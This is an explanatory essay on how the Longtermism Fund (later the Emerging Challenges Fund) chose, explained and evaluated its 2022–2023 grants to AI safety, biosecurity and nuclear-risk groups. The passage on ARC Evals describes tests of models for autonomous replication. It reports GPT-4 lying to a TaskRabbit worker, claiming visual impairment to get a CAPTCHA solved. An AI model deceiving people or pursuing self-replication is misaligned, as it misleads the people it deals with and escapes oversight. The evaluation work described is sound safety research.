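# How Giving What We Can's Longtermism Fund chose and explained its grants

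## The fund's criteria and how Longview selected grants

The Longtermism Fund pooled donations of any size, and professional grantmakers decided which charities received the money. Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving, and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, opened it in August 2022. It was renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023, and Longview still chose the grants. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million by the time of Longview's 2026 closure notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*.

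Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. People who hold it often argue that, if humanity survives, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and that these future people have no votes or money to advance their interests. Much longtermist giving goes to preventing disasters. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if civilisation never recovered. The same organisations tend to work on both kinds of risk, so a donor who cares mainly about people alive today may end up funding the same projects as a longtermist.

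Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, expected longtermism to reach a much wider public, partly because the philosopher William MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*. They wanted to offer something to new readers who asked what they could do. They thought some would do best to change career, but that donating was more accessible for most people. They saw GiveWell's success as the best case. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, by then moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had drawn on more than a hundred thousand individual donors.

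Giving What We Can initiated the fund. As Townsend recounted in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (2023), it saw a need for a fund that backed larger and more easily understood projects, and it asked Longview to run the grantmaking because of Longview's reputation and because the two had similar aims. Longview did the research and chose the grantees and the amounts. Giving What We Can took the donations through its platform and wrote both the launch text and the public reports on the grants. In November 2023, after the fund's first fifteen months, Longview took over the communications as well, so that Giving What We Can could judge the fund more impartially.

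### Scope and criteria

In 2022, the fund's scope covered work that reduces existential and catastrophic risks, such as those from pandemics, nuclear war and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). It also covered work that promotes, improves and applies longtermist ideas. Townsend and colleagues named four likely grantees, all working on particular risks: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on pandemics, the Council on Strategic Risks on nuclear weapons policy, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence on keeping AI systems safe and under control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI on AI policy. None of the four existed mainly to spread longtermist ideas.

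The fund had two further criteria. The first was legibility, which meant that a grantee had a compelling and transparent case for its cost-effectiveness (the good it does per dollar) that most donors interested in longtermism would understand. The second was the many-donors criterion, a preference for organisations that benefit from having many donors instead of one large funder. Townsend and colleagues gave the example of groups promoting longtermist ideas to the public, which may be more effective if they are "democratically funded". Donors had no vote on the grants and a single adviser picked the grantees, so the phrase describes where the money came from better than how the fund spent it.

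The fund joined these criteria with "and/or", so an organisation could qualify on either. A charity with an easily explained programme and one foundation behind it could qualify on legibility alone, and a technically obscure project could qualify if it stood to gain from broad support. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the report on the first grants, kept the "and/or". Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), the report on the next round, also kept it, although its summary omitted the wording about what most donors would understand.

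Elsewhere, though, Townsend wrote as if every grantee had to be legible. In the comments under the announcement he referred to the fund's "requirement for legibility", and in 2023 he listed a required degree of understandability among the fund's features. A grant that was hard to understand would have failed such a requirement but might have met the criteria under the "and/or" wording.

Townsend and colleagues also promised to put more emphasis on explaining the reasoning behind each grant, in terms that would make sense to people with varying levels of background. This is separate from choosing legible grantees, because a donor may easily understand what a pandemic research centre does without knowing why Longview chose it over other candidates.

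### The older fund

Longtermist donors already had a pooled fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017. It was one of several funds at EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. It mostly made small and medium grants to individuals, such as early-career researchers, and to new organisations. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, which averages about $37,000 each. Anyone could apply, and the fund accepted 37.4 per cent of applications. Fifty-two of the grantees asked for their grants not to be reported publicly.

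Townsend and colleagues called the Long-Term Future Fund an excellent choice for donors who knew the field well. They wrote that the fund had deliberately not made public accessibility a factor in its grantmaking, and they expected many newer donors to prefer larger organisations whose work takes less background to understand. EA Funds had considered a "Legible Longtermism Fund". Townsend believed its staff liked the idea but lacked the capacity to carry it out.

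### How Longview investigated a grant

Longview Philanthropy describes its method on an undated page of its website. Copies from September 2025 (*Our Grantmaking Principles*) and April 2026 (*Grantmaking*) give the same steps in nearly the same words. Townsend linked to the page in November 2023 and described the same five principles and the same narrowing from a longlist, so the method was probably much the same when Longview chose the fund's early grants.

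Longview calls itself risk-neutral, which roughly means that it values a one-in-ten chance of helping a thousand people as highly as the certainty of helping a hundred. It also practises what it calls hits-based giving, an idea from venture capital. It looks for neglected projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff, and relies on a few great successes to justify the rest. Such grants can be the hardest for an outsider to follow, so Longview's general approach was in some tension with the legibility criterion from the start.

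Longview's staff begin by mapping problems together with outside experts. Longview looks for problems where a solution would have a huge impact, quick progress is possible, and few others are working. Within each problem, it then looks for the sub-fields where more money would achieve the most. As an example, Longview says that before COVID-19 it sought out projects on faster vaccine production because they offered an unusually practical way to stop a pandemic.

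Next comes a longlist of projects, which Longview draws from its own research and from its network of experts. Staff take the most promising of these and work out what they would need to know before recommending a grant. Nine questions guide this first stage:

- What will the grant's biggest effects be?
- Which key premises does the case for it rest on?
- What would happen if Longview did not recommend it?
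- What are the grantee's strengths and weaknesses?
- How competent are the key people?
- How should one think about its cost-effectiveness?
- What is the track record of this kind of work?
- Why might the grant fail?
- What harm or other downside could it bring?

The question about what would happen without the grant concerns the counterfactual. If another funder would have paid for the project anyway, the grant's real effect is whatever that funder does with the money it saves, a problem that grantmakers call fungibility. The questions about effects and premises help to bring out a project's theory of change, the steps by which it is supposed to have its effect. Writing these steps down lets a reader see which is weakest. A workshop on nuclear escalation, for instance, reduces risk only if experts agree on something useful, officials hear of it, and policy changes.

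In the second stage, the investigators try to settle whatever the first left open. They ask what new information has come up and which questions remain, fix the final budget, and write down concrete predictions about the grant's effects. If at least two team members then regard the opportunity as "exceptional", Longview recommends it to the philanthropists it advises, with a written report.

Requiring two enthusiasts is less demanding than requiring a majority, and it suits hits-based giving because a long shot will seldom convince a whole team. How demanding it is depends on the meaning of "exceptional", which Longview does not define. Townsend found that Longview had no single measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed bar for funding. Staff roughly ranked the candidates and funded from the top, while also considering whether to save the money or pass an opportunity to another funder. Longview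 defended this by saying that it made few enough grants to keep the alternatives in mind, and that maintaining a formal bar would take time away from finding and assessing projects. That is reasonable for a small team, but it leaves outsiders without a threshold against which to check a decision.

After a grant is paid out, Longview holds regular check-ins and asks whether the grant has done better or worse than expected and whether it would make the same grant again. It investigates again before any renewal.

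### From Longview's general work to the fund's grants

Giving What We Can explained in December 2022 that Longview chose the fund's grants in two steps. Longview first identified the most cost-effective opportunities through its general work, which took its team thousands of hours a year, and then chose among them according to the fund's scope. It therefore applied legibility and the many-donors criterion only to projects that had already impressed it on other grounds. Because Longview did not run a separate search for the fund, the small fund did not have to pay for its own research staff. This also tied the fund closely to Longview's worldview, because a project that Longview's general work had missed had little chance of reaching the fund.

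Organisations could not apply to the fund, so a group without links to Longview's staff or its experts depended on somebody noticing it. When a reader asked about open applications at the launch, Townsend replied that the fund would not take them for the time being and would review this within the first year.

Longview did more of the checking itself for some grants than for others. An April 2024 copy of Giving What We Can's page about the fund said that grants would "often" go to organisations Longview already knew closely, because it had given them early money, evaluated them thoroughly or helped to found them. In other cases, Longview would rely on its own reading of other funders' evaluations. By February 2026, Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page had changed "often" to "sometimes". The two-stage investigation therefore describes how Longview generally worked, but other funders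 may have done much of the investigating for some of the fund's grants.

In the comments on the announcement, the forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a related worry that none of the listed fund managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity, and that AI grants in particular can be hard to evaluate. Townsend answered that all of Longview's team would contribute, and that the fund would rely heavily on outside expertise in these subjects, including that of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation active in the same field. Longview later hired more specialists, but none of the four managers it listed in 2026 specialised in biosecurity. They were its chief executive, two nuclear weapons specialists and an AI programme officer.

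Grant sizes depended on how much the fund had and how much the grantees needed. For the first round, Longview based the amounts on donations received by 20 December 2022. It spread that round across several causes because even expert grantmakers were unsure which risk an extra dollar would reduce most. Giving What We Can expected later rounds to be spread across causes too, but said that a lasting difference in cost-effectiveness between causes would probably outweigh the wish for variety.

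### The launch debate on legibility

Sempere wrote that a legible fund might help longtermist giving to grow while screening out some opportunities. His main question was whether the organisers expected the best opportunities to lie above or below their bar for legibility. His intuition was that they might lie below it.

A commenter called Linch thought the drawback was smaller than it looked, because skilled grantmakers should be able to recognise a project that is excellent but hard to explain and can forward it to another funder. Sempere conceded that this was a good point. Caleb, who worked at EA Funds and had taken part in some of the planning, added that such projects already had good options in the Long-Term Future Fund and in a grants programme funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, while admitting to probable bias. Townsend agreed that the fund could refer promising but hard-to-explain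 projects elsewhere.

Referral to other funders works only if they have money. FTX collapsed three months later, and its grants programme ended with it. The Long-Term Future Fund lasted until 2026, when its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back. EA Funds opened a successor for early-stage AI projects in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page.

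Referral also helps the project more than the donor. If the best opportunities really are illegible, a person who gives to a legible fund is still paying for the second best. Townsend's fuller reply partly answered this objection. He expected the fund to bring in new money and individual donors to cover more of the legible work, so that a larger share of the big funders' money could go to the rest. The argument holds to the extent that big funders do move their money in response and the donor likes what they move it to.

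He also distinguished cost-effectiveness from total benefit. He thought some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might do more good per dollar than a typical grant from the new fund, although this was hard to judge before the new fund had made any. But he looked through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and FTX's Future Fund, and it seemed to him that a significant amount of longtermist money already went to work that ordinary donors could understand, so the new fund would not run short of good grantees. Legibility might even help in some cases, because some organisations would rather take money from a fund that has many donors and gives clear reasons for its grants. Linch found this the most exciting part of the case for the fund, since a new kind of funder could make good grants possible that existing funders could not.

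Townsend gave these answers as a researcher at Giving What We Can and noted that Longview was mainly responsible for grantmaking. In the 2023 evaluation, he withdrew his remark about the smaller grants, saying he had understood both funds much less well when he made it. The evaluation found no clear reason to think that an extra dollar would do more good in one fund than in the other.

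## The grants of December 2022 and August 2023

The Longtermism Fund made nine grants totaling $737,000 in its first year, four in December 2022 and five in August 2023. For each grant, Giving What We Can published a short description of the grantee's work, with a sentence or two from Longview on its reasons for the grant and what the money would pay for.

### The first round

By 20 December 2022, 295 donors had given the fund just over $175,000, an average of about $600 each, and Giving What We Can announced four grants totaling $175,000.

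The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley, received $70,000 for graduate students, affiliated researchers and research infrastructure. CHAI studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. One of its subjects is value learning, in which a system infers people's preferences instead of following a goal a programmer has written. Longview recommended CHAI for its record of training researchers and building AI alignment into an academic field.

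SecureBio received $60,000 for research scientists, a trial of air sanitisation and a new policy unit. Its leader, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, invented CRISPR-based gene drives, which use gene editing to spread a genetic change through a wild population. SecureBio was working to prevent malicious use of DNA synthesis, detect the next pandemic very early and improve protective equipment. Longview cited SecureBio's focus on the most extreme biological risks and its record of developing promising approaches to them.

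The General Longtermism Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, received $30,000 for researchers, fellows and research support. The team studied strategy, including how much money, if any, longtermists should put into new causes. Longview cited Rethink Priorities' record of producing research that helps people make decisions, and the promise of its plans on existential risk. Of the nine grants, this one came closest to the part of the fund's scope that covered improving longtermist ideas.

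The Council on Strategic Risks received $15,000, the smallest of the nine grants, for nuclear policy development, advocacy and fellowships. Longview said it chose the council for its focus on the most extreme nuclear risks, its ability to propose concrete policies that would make escalation to nuclear war less likely, and its strong networks among US and international security experts.

CHAI and the Council on Strategic Risks were two of the four likely grantees the fund had named at its launch. The other two, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI, received nothing in either round.

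### The second round

By August 2023 the number of donors had doubled to 598, and they had given more than $750,000 since the launch. The second round of grants totaled $562,000, and the average grant rose from about $44,000 to about $112,000.

ARC Evals received the largest grant, $220,000, mainly for staff and possibly for computing. It was then the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center and is now an independent non-profit called METR. Under its approach to AI governance, somebody tests whether a powerful new system is capable of catastrophic acts before a company releases it. If it is, the company must give strong guarantees that the system will not carry them out. ARC Evals worked mostly on the testing, and looked in particular for what it called autonomous replication, meaning an AI system's ability to keep itself running on a cloud server, acquire money and computing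 power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic had given ARC Evals early access to GPT-4 and Claude. ARC Evals concluded that neither model could manage even fairly basic steps towards replicating itself, although GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to be a visually impaired person. Longview based its recommendation on the project's strong plan and promising early progress. In Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*, a page for prospective donors, Longview added that the project had one of the most promising and direct paths to influencing AI governance.

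Harvard professors Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas received $110,000 for interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of AI systems to explain why they produce the results they do. Most of the money was for a computing cluster and for graduate students or postdoctoral fellows. To show how little was understood about AI systems, Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* cited OpenAI's attempt to explain the individual neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, which found reasonably clear explanations for about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons. Neurons are hard to explain partly because a single one commonly represents several concepts, a problem Wattenberg had helped to study.

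The two professors planned to look for models of the world inside neural networks, such as a representation of the board in the game Othello, and to build tools that other researchers could use. They also hoped eventually to make a dashboard that displays an AI system's internal models of its user and itself, which might help developers detect deception. Giving What We Can warned that nobody yet knew whether this was feasible. Longview's stated reason for the grant was that other experts had reviewed the professors' earlier work very favourably. Longview had also met the professors to discuss their plans and considered how likely these were to produce the kind of interpretability that reduces catastrophic risk.

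NTI | Bio, the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), received $100,000 for a project on discouraging states from developing biological weapons. Most of the money would pay for a workshop where leading experts would draw up recommendations. Longview thought this was probably the most promising work that NTI | Bio could not otherwise pay for, and noted that NTI had run similar projects before.

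The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics (CCDD), a group at Harvard's school of public health that models infectious disease, received $80,000 towards the salary of its Director of Research and Administration. Longview called the post a "force multiplier", meaning a good administrator makes all the centre's scientists more productive, and said the centre urgently needed money for it. The case for the grant therefore depends on the quality of the centre's other work. According to Giving What We Can's *Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics (CCDD)*, Longview had reviewed that work several times since 2020 and found it cost-effective. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the centre gave New York and other municipalities simulations of what to expect.

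The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, received $52,000 towards a study of how a conventional war might turn nuclear. Giving What We Can's *Grant to the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment* describes a planned series of workshops over fifteen months, probably one each on war between the United States and North Korea, China and Russia. Before each workshop, Carnegie's staff would write four paths to nuclear war, two deliberate and two unintentional. Participants would choose two of the paths, try to estimate the probability of escalation along each, and compare measures that might prevent it. Carnegie would then publish a short report and brief officials privately. Longview cited the project's direct relevance to the most extreme nuclear risks and the team's record of analysis that policymakers take seriously. It also expected officials to listen, because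 James Acton, who co-led the project, already dealt with senior people in government and defence.

### Spreading the money across causes

| Cause | December 2022 | August 2023 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $70,000 (40%) | $330,000 (59%) | $400,000 (54%) |
| Biosecurity | $60,000 (34%) | $180,000 (32%) | $240,000 (33%) |
| Nuclear weapons | $15,000 (9%) | $52,000 (9%) | $67,000 (9%) |
| Research across several risks | $30,000 (17%) | none | $30,000 (4%) |
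| Total | $175,000 | $562,000 | $737,000 |

The fund spread its money mainly because experts were unsure where the next dollar would do the most good. Giving What We Can added that the major risks differ in size, in severity and in how many promising projects still need money. It wanted the first round to represent how the fund might divide its money in later rounds, and it saw showing donors a range of approaches as another benefit.

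Uncertainty alone is a weak reason for a risk-neutral grantmaker to spread money. If it estimates that a dollar does ten units of good in AI safety and nine in biosecurity, then however unsure it is of both figures, it expects to do the most good by giving everything to AI safety until the best projects there are fully funded and the next dollar does less than nine. A round of $175,000 was unlikely to reach that point. The case for spreading is better if the causes looked roughly equal, because the fund then gave up little expected good by supporting several, and doing so made it a reasonable default for donors who disagreed about which risk mattered most.

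Giving What We Can had said that a lasting difference in cost-effectiveness between causes would probably outweigh variety, but it had not said how large the difference had to be or how long it had to last. Longview also had no single measure of a grant's benefit, so an outsider would have struggled to tell whether a difference was large and lasting enough.

AI's share rose from 40 to 59 per cent, but this is weak evidence that the fund was starting to concentrate on one cause. Biosecurity and nuclear weapons kept nearly the same shares, and AI gained roughly what research across several risks lost. One grant, to ARC Evals, also accounts for much of the rise. Without it, AI would have received 32 per cent of the second round.

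### How the grants fit the criteria

All nine grants fell within the fund's scope, and eight funded work on a particular risk. None went to a group that mainly promoted longtermist ideas to the public, although Townsend and colleagues had used such groups as their example of organisations that might benefit from having many donors.

Legibility is harder to judge. A donor with no background could understand what each grantee did, but the criterion asked for a transparent case that the work was cost-effective. None of the published reasons estimated cost-effectiveness or compared the grantee with a project that Longview had turned down. In seven of the nine, Longview relied at least partly on the grantee's track record. That is sensible evidence for work whose results may take decades to appear, but a donor who has never heard of CHAI cannot easily check Longview's judgment that it has trained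 alignment researchers well.

The case for ARC Evals was more transparent because it described a plan that a donor could follow and dispute. A sceptic could point out that testing a dangerous system achieves little unless somebody can make its developer provide the guarantees, which ARC Evals had no power to do. A donor could scrutinise the Carnegie project in the same way, and might doubt that experts can usefully estimate the probability of a nuclear war or that officials would act on the estimates.

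In the two reports, Longview did not say that any of the nine grantees would benefit from having many donors, so donors had no example of that criterion being applied. The "and/or" wording did not require Longview to say so, and it may have considered the point privately, because its internal notes covered more than the published sentences.

ARC Evals would have been a natural candidate, because an organisation that tests AI companies' products is more credible if it does not depend on those companies for money. Beth Barnes, who led the project, later explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Money from hundreds of unconnected people would help an organisation avoid this dependence. It would do less to protect a grantee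 from suddenly losing support, because the fund passed on the donations in one payment, on one adviser's decision.

### Fungibility

To illustrate fungibility, suppose that a charity could use $600,000, a foundation plans to give it $500,000, and the fund gives it $100,000. If the foundation keeps to its plan, the charity has $600,000, and the fund's donors have paid for $100,000 of extra work there. But if the foundation cuts its gift to $400,000, the charity has $500,000, the same as it would have had without the fund. The foundation spends the other $100,000 on the next project on its list, so the fund's donors have in effect paid for that project.

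How much this matters depends on how much good the next project does. Suppose the charity does ten units of good for every $1,000 and the next project does eight. The fund's $100,000 then adds 1,000 units if the foundation changes nothing, and 800 if it withdraws the full amount. If the foundation withdraws $60,000, the fund's grant adds 400 units at the charity and 480 at the next project, for a total of 880. A donor who shares the foundation's judgement loses little in any of these cases. A donor who thinks the next project is worthless would count only 400 units if the foundation withdraws $60,000, and none if it withdraws the full amount.

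Townsend and colleagues acknowledged at the launch that major funders would in many cases give less to organisations because the fund had supported them. They thought this was mostly good, because those funders could then spend more elsewhere, but they warned that people whose values differed from those of Open Philanthropy or of Longview's other work might not want to donate. This is awkward for a fund that promoted itself on legibility, because a donor who chose it to support work that is easy to understand might end up paying for an obscure project that a foundation had planned to fund next.

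They also expected the problem to shrink as the fund grew, because it might build the capacity to find projects that nobody else would have supported. It had not done so by August 2023, and was still choosing from opportunities found through Longview's general work. They also argued that many grantees would rather have a large pool of individual donors than a single foundation, so in a well-organised system individuals would support those grantees and foundations would concentrate on niche areas. This is the many-donors criterion, and the published reasons for the nine grants do not show that it influenced any of them.

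Another reply was that plenty of valuable work still lacked money. The FTX Future Fund had accepted only 4 per cent of the applications in its 2022 round, and with more money in the field, funders could lower their bar and support more projects. The low acceptance rate is poor evidence for this, since most of the rejected applications may have been weak. Better evidence appeared after FTX collapsed in November 2022, when Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) recalled warning at the time that, with more opportunities to choose between, Open Philanthropy would have to fund a smaller share of them and might drop or shrink grants it would previously have made. The Longtermism Fund announced its first grants a few weeks into this pause. Because Open Philanthropy was less likely to fill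 every gap while cutting back, the Longtermism Fund's grants were more likely to support work that would otherwise have gone unfunded, and any money they freed for other funders was more likely to reach a good project.

The shortage continued into August 2023, the month of the second round, when EA Funds reported that the Long-Term Future Fund was $1 million a month short. Open Philanthropy was matching donations to that fund, and said that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants. So when a donation did free some of Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, that money was likely to be spent on other longtermist work.

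Some grantees received much more from other funders than from the fund. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, committed $11,955,246 to CHAI over five years, as recorded in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The fund's $70,000 grant to CHAI was about 3 per cent of the average yearly amount of that commitment. It was too small to make CHAI noticeably less dependent on one large funder, and a foundation giving on that scale could easily have supplied it.

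In January 2024, five months after the fund announced its $110,000 grant to the Harvard professors, Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for their research (Good Ventures, *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*, 2024). The fund's money may have let them start sooner, or Open Philanthropy might have covered the same costs if the fund had not.

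ARC Evals was raising money from several sources. Giving What We Can wrote that, as of July 2023, ARC Evals could make good use of millions of dollars over the next eighteen months. Even if that meant only $2 million, the fund's $220,000 grant covered about a ninth of it. Longview could not say whether any of the grant would be spent on computing, because that depended on how much other funders gave. The grant probably paid for extra staff if ARC Evals fell short of its target, but if it reached the target, another funder may have given less as a result. ARC Evals, now called METR, later attracted major philanthropic support, including funding announced in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) from a collective whose members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott.

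The fund was much firmer about NTI | Bio, saying that the workshop project was unlikely to go ahead without the grant. It had a particular reason to be explicit, because in June 2023 the charity analysts SoGive had rated NTI, the parent organisation, as "too rich" to need donations. NTI held about $85 million in net assets and spent about $20 million a year, so it could have run for more than four years with no income. SoGive's usual limit is eighteen months. NTI told SoGive that it disagreed with the premise but did not explain why. Giving What We Can replied in a footnote that the grant could be spent only on this project, so NTI's reserves were not directly relevant, and that the fund had not come to a view on SoGive's findings.

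SoGive's analysis partly supports this answer. SoGive thought that a large gift tied to a specific purpose would probably lead to more activity even at a rich charity, whereas small or untied gifts were likely to end up in the reserves. But it also warned that a restriction may make no real difference. If NTI would have held the workshop anyway, the grant only frees $100,000 of NTI's own money. NTI could have afforded the workshop, since the sum was little more than a thousandth of its net assets, and Open Philanthropy has separately recommended $7,831,500 over three years for NTI's biological work, partly to strengthen the international regime against biological weapons. The fund's claim depends on what NTI would have chosen to do without the grant, and the fund did not explain how Longview had established that.

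CCDD's funding gap came from other funders' rules. Most of the centre's money came from the US government and large foundations, and it generally had to be spent directly on research, not on administrators. A fund without those restrictions therefore had a good chance of paying for someone to manage grants and staff whom the centre would otherwise have lacked. The evidence came from the centre itself, which had told Longview that the post could be difficult to fund, and some foundations may not have had the same rules. Open Philanthropy has recommended $190,000 for the centre, and described the purpose only as supporting it.

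## The public reasons for grants and the 2023 evaluation

In the comments on the announcement by Townsend and colleagues, Sempere asked whether the Longtermism Fund would publish write-ups like those of EA Funds. Townsend replied that donors would get a report whenever the fund paid out money, probably twice a year. He had not settled on a format but aimed to explain the reasoning behind each grant.

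### What donors could read

For each of the nine grants, Longview named the amount and gave its reason after the words "on the basis". In every case but one, it added a sentence on how the money would be used. In its 44-word statement on the Harvard interpretability grant, the entire reason is "excellent reviews of their prior work".

Donors could learn from these statements what Longview liked about a grantee, but not what it doubted or what results it expected. One donor who commented on Giving What We Can's December 2022 report was grateful for the transparency, but hoped for more in-depth reasoning in future and updates on what the grants had achieved.

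The August 2023 report partly met the first request. Giving What We Can wrote longer descriptions. For NTI | Bio and CCDD, it also explained why other funding might not be available, which it had not done for any grant in the first round. It published separate pages with more detail on some grantees, but it did not report how the first four grants were going.

Longview Philanthropy says it gives the major donors it advises a much fuller report. The report first summarises how the grant should lead to impact, then gives the key premises and the evidence for them. Next, Longview presents the best case against the grant, states its uncertainties, and explains why it recommends the grant anyway. It also includes numerical predictions of the main outcomes, with a probability for each, and a plan for monitoring progress.

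If Longview had published predictions, the fund's donors could have checked them, which they cannot do with a phrase like "excellent reviews". Suppose Longview had given a 60 per cent chance that ARC Evals would test a third company's models within a year. A year later, donors could have looked up whether it had. After a few dozen such predictions, they could have seen whether events Longview called 60 per cent likely happened about 60 per cent of the time.

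Major donors may not always have received all of this in 2023. Townsend found that forecasts were optional in Longview's investigations, and that the documents Longview sent to donors generally covered fewer considerations than its staff had weighed.

Longview also has reasons to keep some of its thinking private. It runs several funds for people who give more than $100,000 and sends the reports on them directly to donors. Longview says this lets it use those funds for confidential projects and for ambitious ones whose results are harder to predict. A grantmaker can hardly publish a frank view of a director's weaknesses, so a public report will nearly always contain less than a private one. But many doubts are about an approach rather than a person, and sharing those wouldn't violate anyone's privacy. For instance, Longview could have told donors that officials might ignore Carnegie's estimates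 of nuclear risk.

### Corrections and delays

Giving What We Can publicly acknowledged mistakes in running the fund. In a footnote to the first report, it admitted that it had briefly published the wrong grant sizes. It also said in that report that the fund would pay the grants in January 2023, but later wrote that it should not have given a date because it did not fully control the timing. Before the fund could pay a grant, it had to carry out due diligence on the grantee, the grantee sometimes had to do the same for the fund, and the two had to sign an agreement.

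Giving What We Can waited until all five second-round grantees had passed due diligence to publish its report on the round. It apologised for publishing two months later than it would have liked, which it attributed partly to delays in paying the grants. A few days before publication, a commenter called Larks had asked on the launch announcement when the next round would be. Townsend promised a report within a week and thanked Larks for the accountability. The fund had originally planned to make grants about once a quarter, but it completed two rounds in its first year.

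These mistakes were administrative. Neither report contains second thoughts about any grantee, although eight months is too short to expect many.

### How Giving What We Can evaluated the fund

Giving What We Can does not assess charities itself but relies on evaluators, which are organisations that recommend charities or make grants. In 2023 it began to examine these evaluators, choosing two each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The two in global catastrophic risks were the Long-Term Future Fund and the Longtermism Fund. In *AMA*, a question session for readers, Hoeijmakers, HF and Townsend (2023) explained that Giving What We Can's donors had given most to the Long-Term Future Fund, so it was more important to evaluate that fund correctly. Longview was included because other fundraising groups were curious about it. In a survey of 16 such groups, six said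 they did not yet rely on Longview but would consider doing so after a favourable review.

According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the team spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation, or one working week for two people, much of it on planning, internal discussion and correspondence. The researchers started from a general list of questions, asked Longview for documents, and then worked out which questions would decide whether to recommend the fund. They concentrated on the quality of Longview's process, the cost-effectiveness of past grants, and the comparison with the Long-Term Future Fund.

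The evaluators saw far more than the public did. Townsend could read almost all of the internal case for several of the fund's grants, and what Longview had told donors about the rest. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations. Longview shared its grantee questionnaires, its internal guide to the process and an annotated list of its advisers as well. Longview had removed identifying details from some of the key considerations because they were sensitive.

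Townsend and Sjir Hoeijmakers, who contributed extensively, had some experience of grantmaking in this field but no deep expertise in its subjects. They did not ask outsiders to comment until they had a draft. More expertise would not have settled everything, because experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and there are no agreed measures of success. Evaluators in global health can at least start from trials that count deaths or illnesses, but nobody can measure whether a workshop prevented a nuclear war.

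Townsend also disclosed a conflict of interest near the top of his report. Giving What We Can was judging a fund it had created, and Townsend had co-written the launch announcement. Giving What We Can and Longview were both projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

To reduce the conflict, Giving What We Can stopped handling the fund's communications partway through the evaluation, and on 28 November 2023 it wrote to past donors about the handover and the new name. Townsend stressed that the grantmaking would stay the same. While the fund's future was undecided, the researchers had not been sure whether they were evaluating the fund or all of Longview's grantmaking, and Townsend acknowledged that they had been slow to clear this up.

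The handover made later evaluations more independent, but it could do little to make this one independent, because it reviewed grants that Giving What We Can had announced and promoted. Townsend's conflict of interest matters most where he praised the fund's scope for suiting a wide range of donors, since his own organisation had wanted that scope. It matters less where he criticised the public reports, because he was mainly criticising Giving What We Can.

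### Two grants in detail

Townsend described two grants at length without naming the grantees. The first came from the Longtermism Fund. Another funder had referred it to Longview, for reasons that he found good but could not disclose. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom he considered among the best qualified people it could have asked, and also spoke to the previous funder, which had technical expertise. Longview's staff examined the technical details in a depth that impressed him and checked references on the people involved, which were very positive. They also considered the grant's size and what would happen without it, and made some of the money conditional on how the first year went.

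Townsend looked for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found no significant ones. But he did not know the technical area, so he had to take most of the key premises from Longview and its advisers. He could confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises, but not that the premises were true.

Longview had made the second grant several years earlier, outside the fund. Townsend could judge this grant more confidently because he knew the grantee and could see how the project had turned out. Longview had discussed possible conflicts of interest, reviewed the grantee's own evaluation of its impact in some depth, and considered how the work might do harm or fail to repeat its past success. Longview's account of the key people was less balanced and contained nothing negative.

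Several funders wanted this grantee to have the money. In such cases, each funder may wait for another to pay, leaving the charity with less than any of them want it to have. Longview had calculated its contribution with the explicit aim of avoiding this, but Townsend could not check the calculation because Longview had redacted it.

Longview had also made concrete forecasts for the years after the grant, but in two follow-up documents it never fully assessed whether they had come true. Townsend checked them using public information and found that the grantee had done as well as Longview forecast or better. This is the only place in the evaluation where he compared Longview's expectations with results. The finding is encouraging, but it covers only one grant, and he did not explain how he had picked it. A fair test of hits-based giving would need many grants, including the failures.

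### Strengths and weaknesses

Townsend was surprised by how large Longview's network was and how actively Longview used it. He saw a list of projects that Longview had helped shape or been the first to fund, and one case in which it was closely involved in creating a new organisation. In many of the files he read, outside specialists had argued for and against the grant, and Longview's staff could generally follow them on technical questions. This partly answers Sempere's worry at the launch that the managers had little background in AI and biosecurity.

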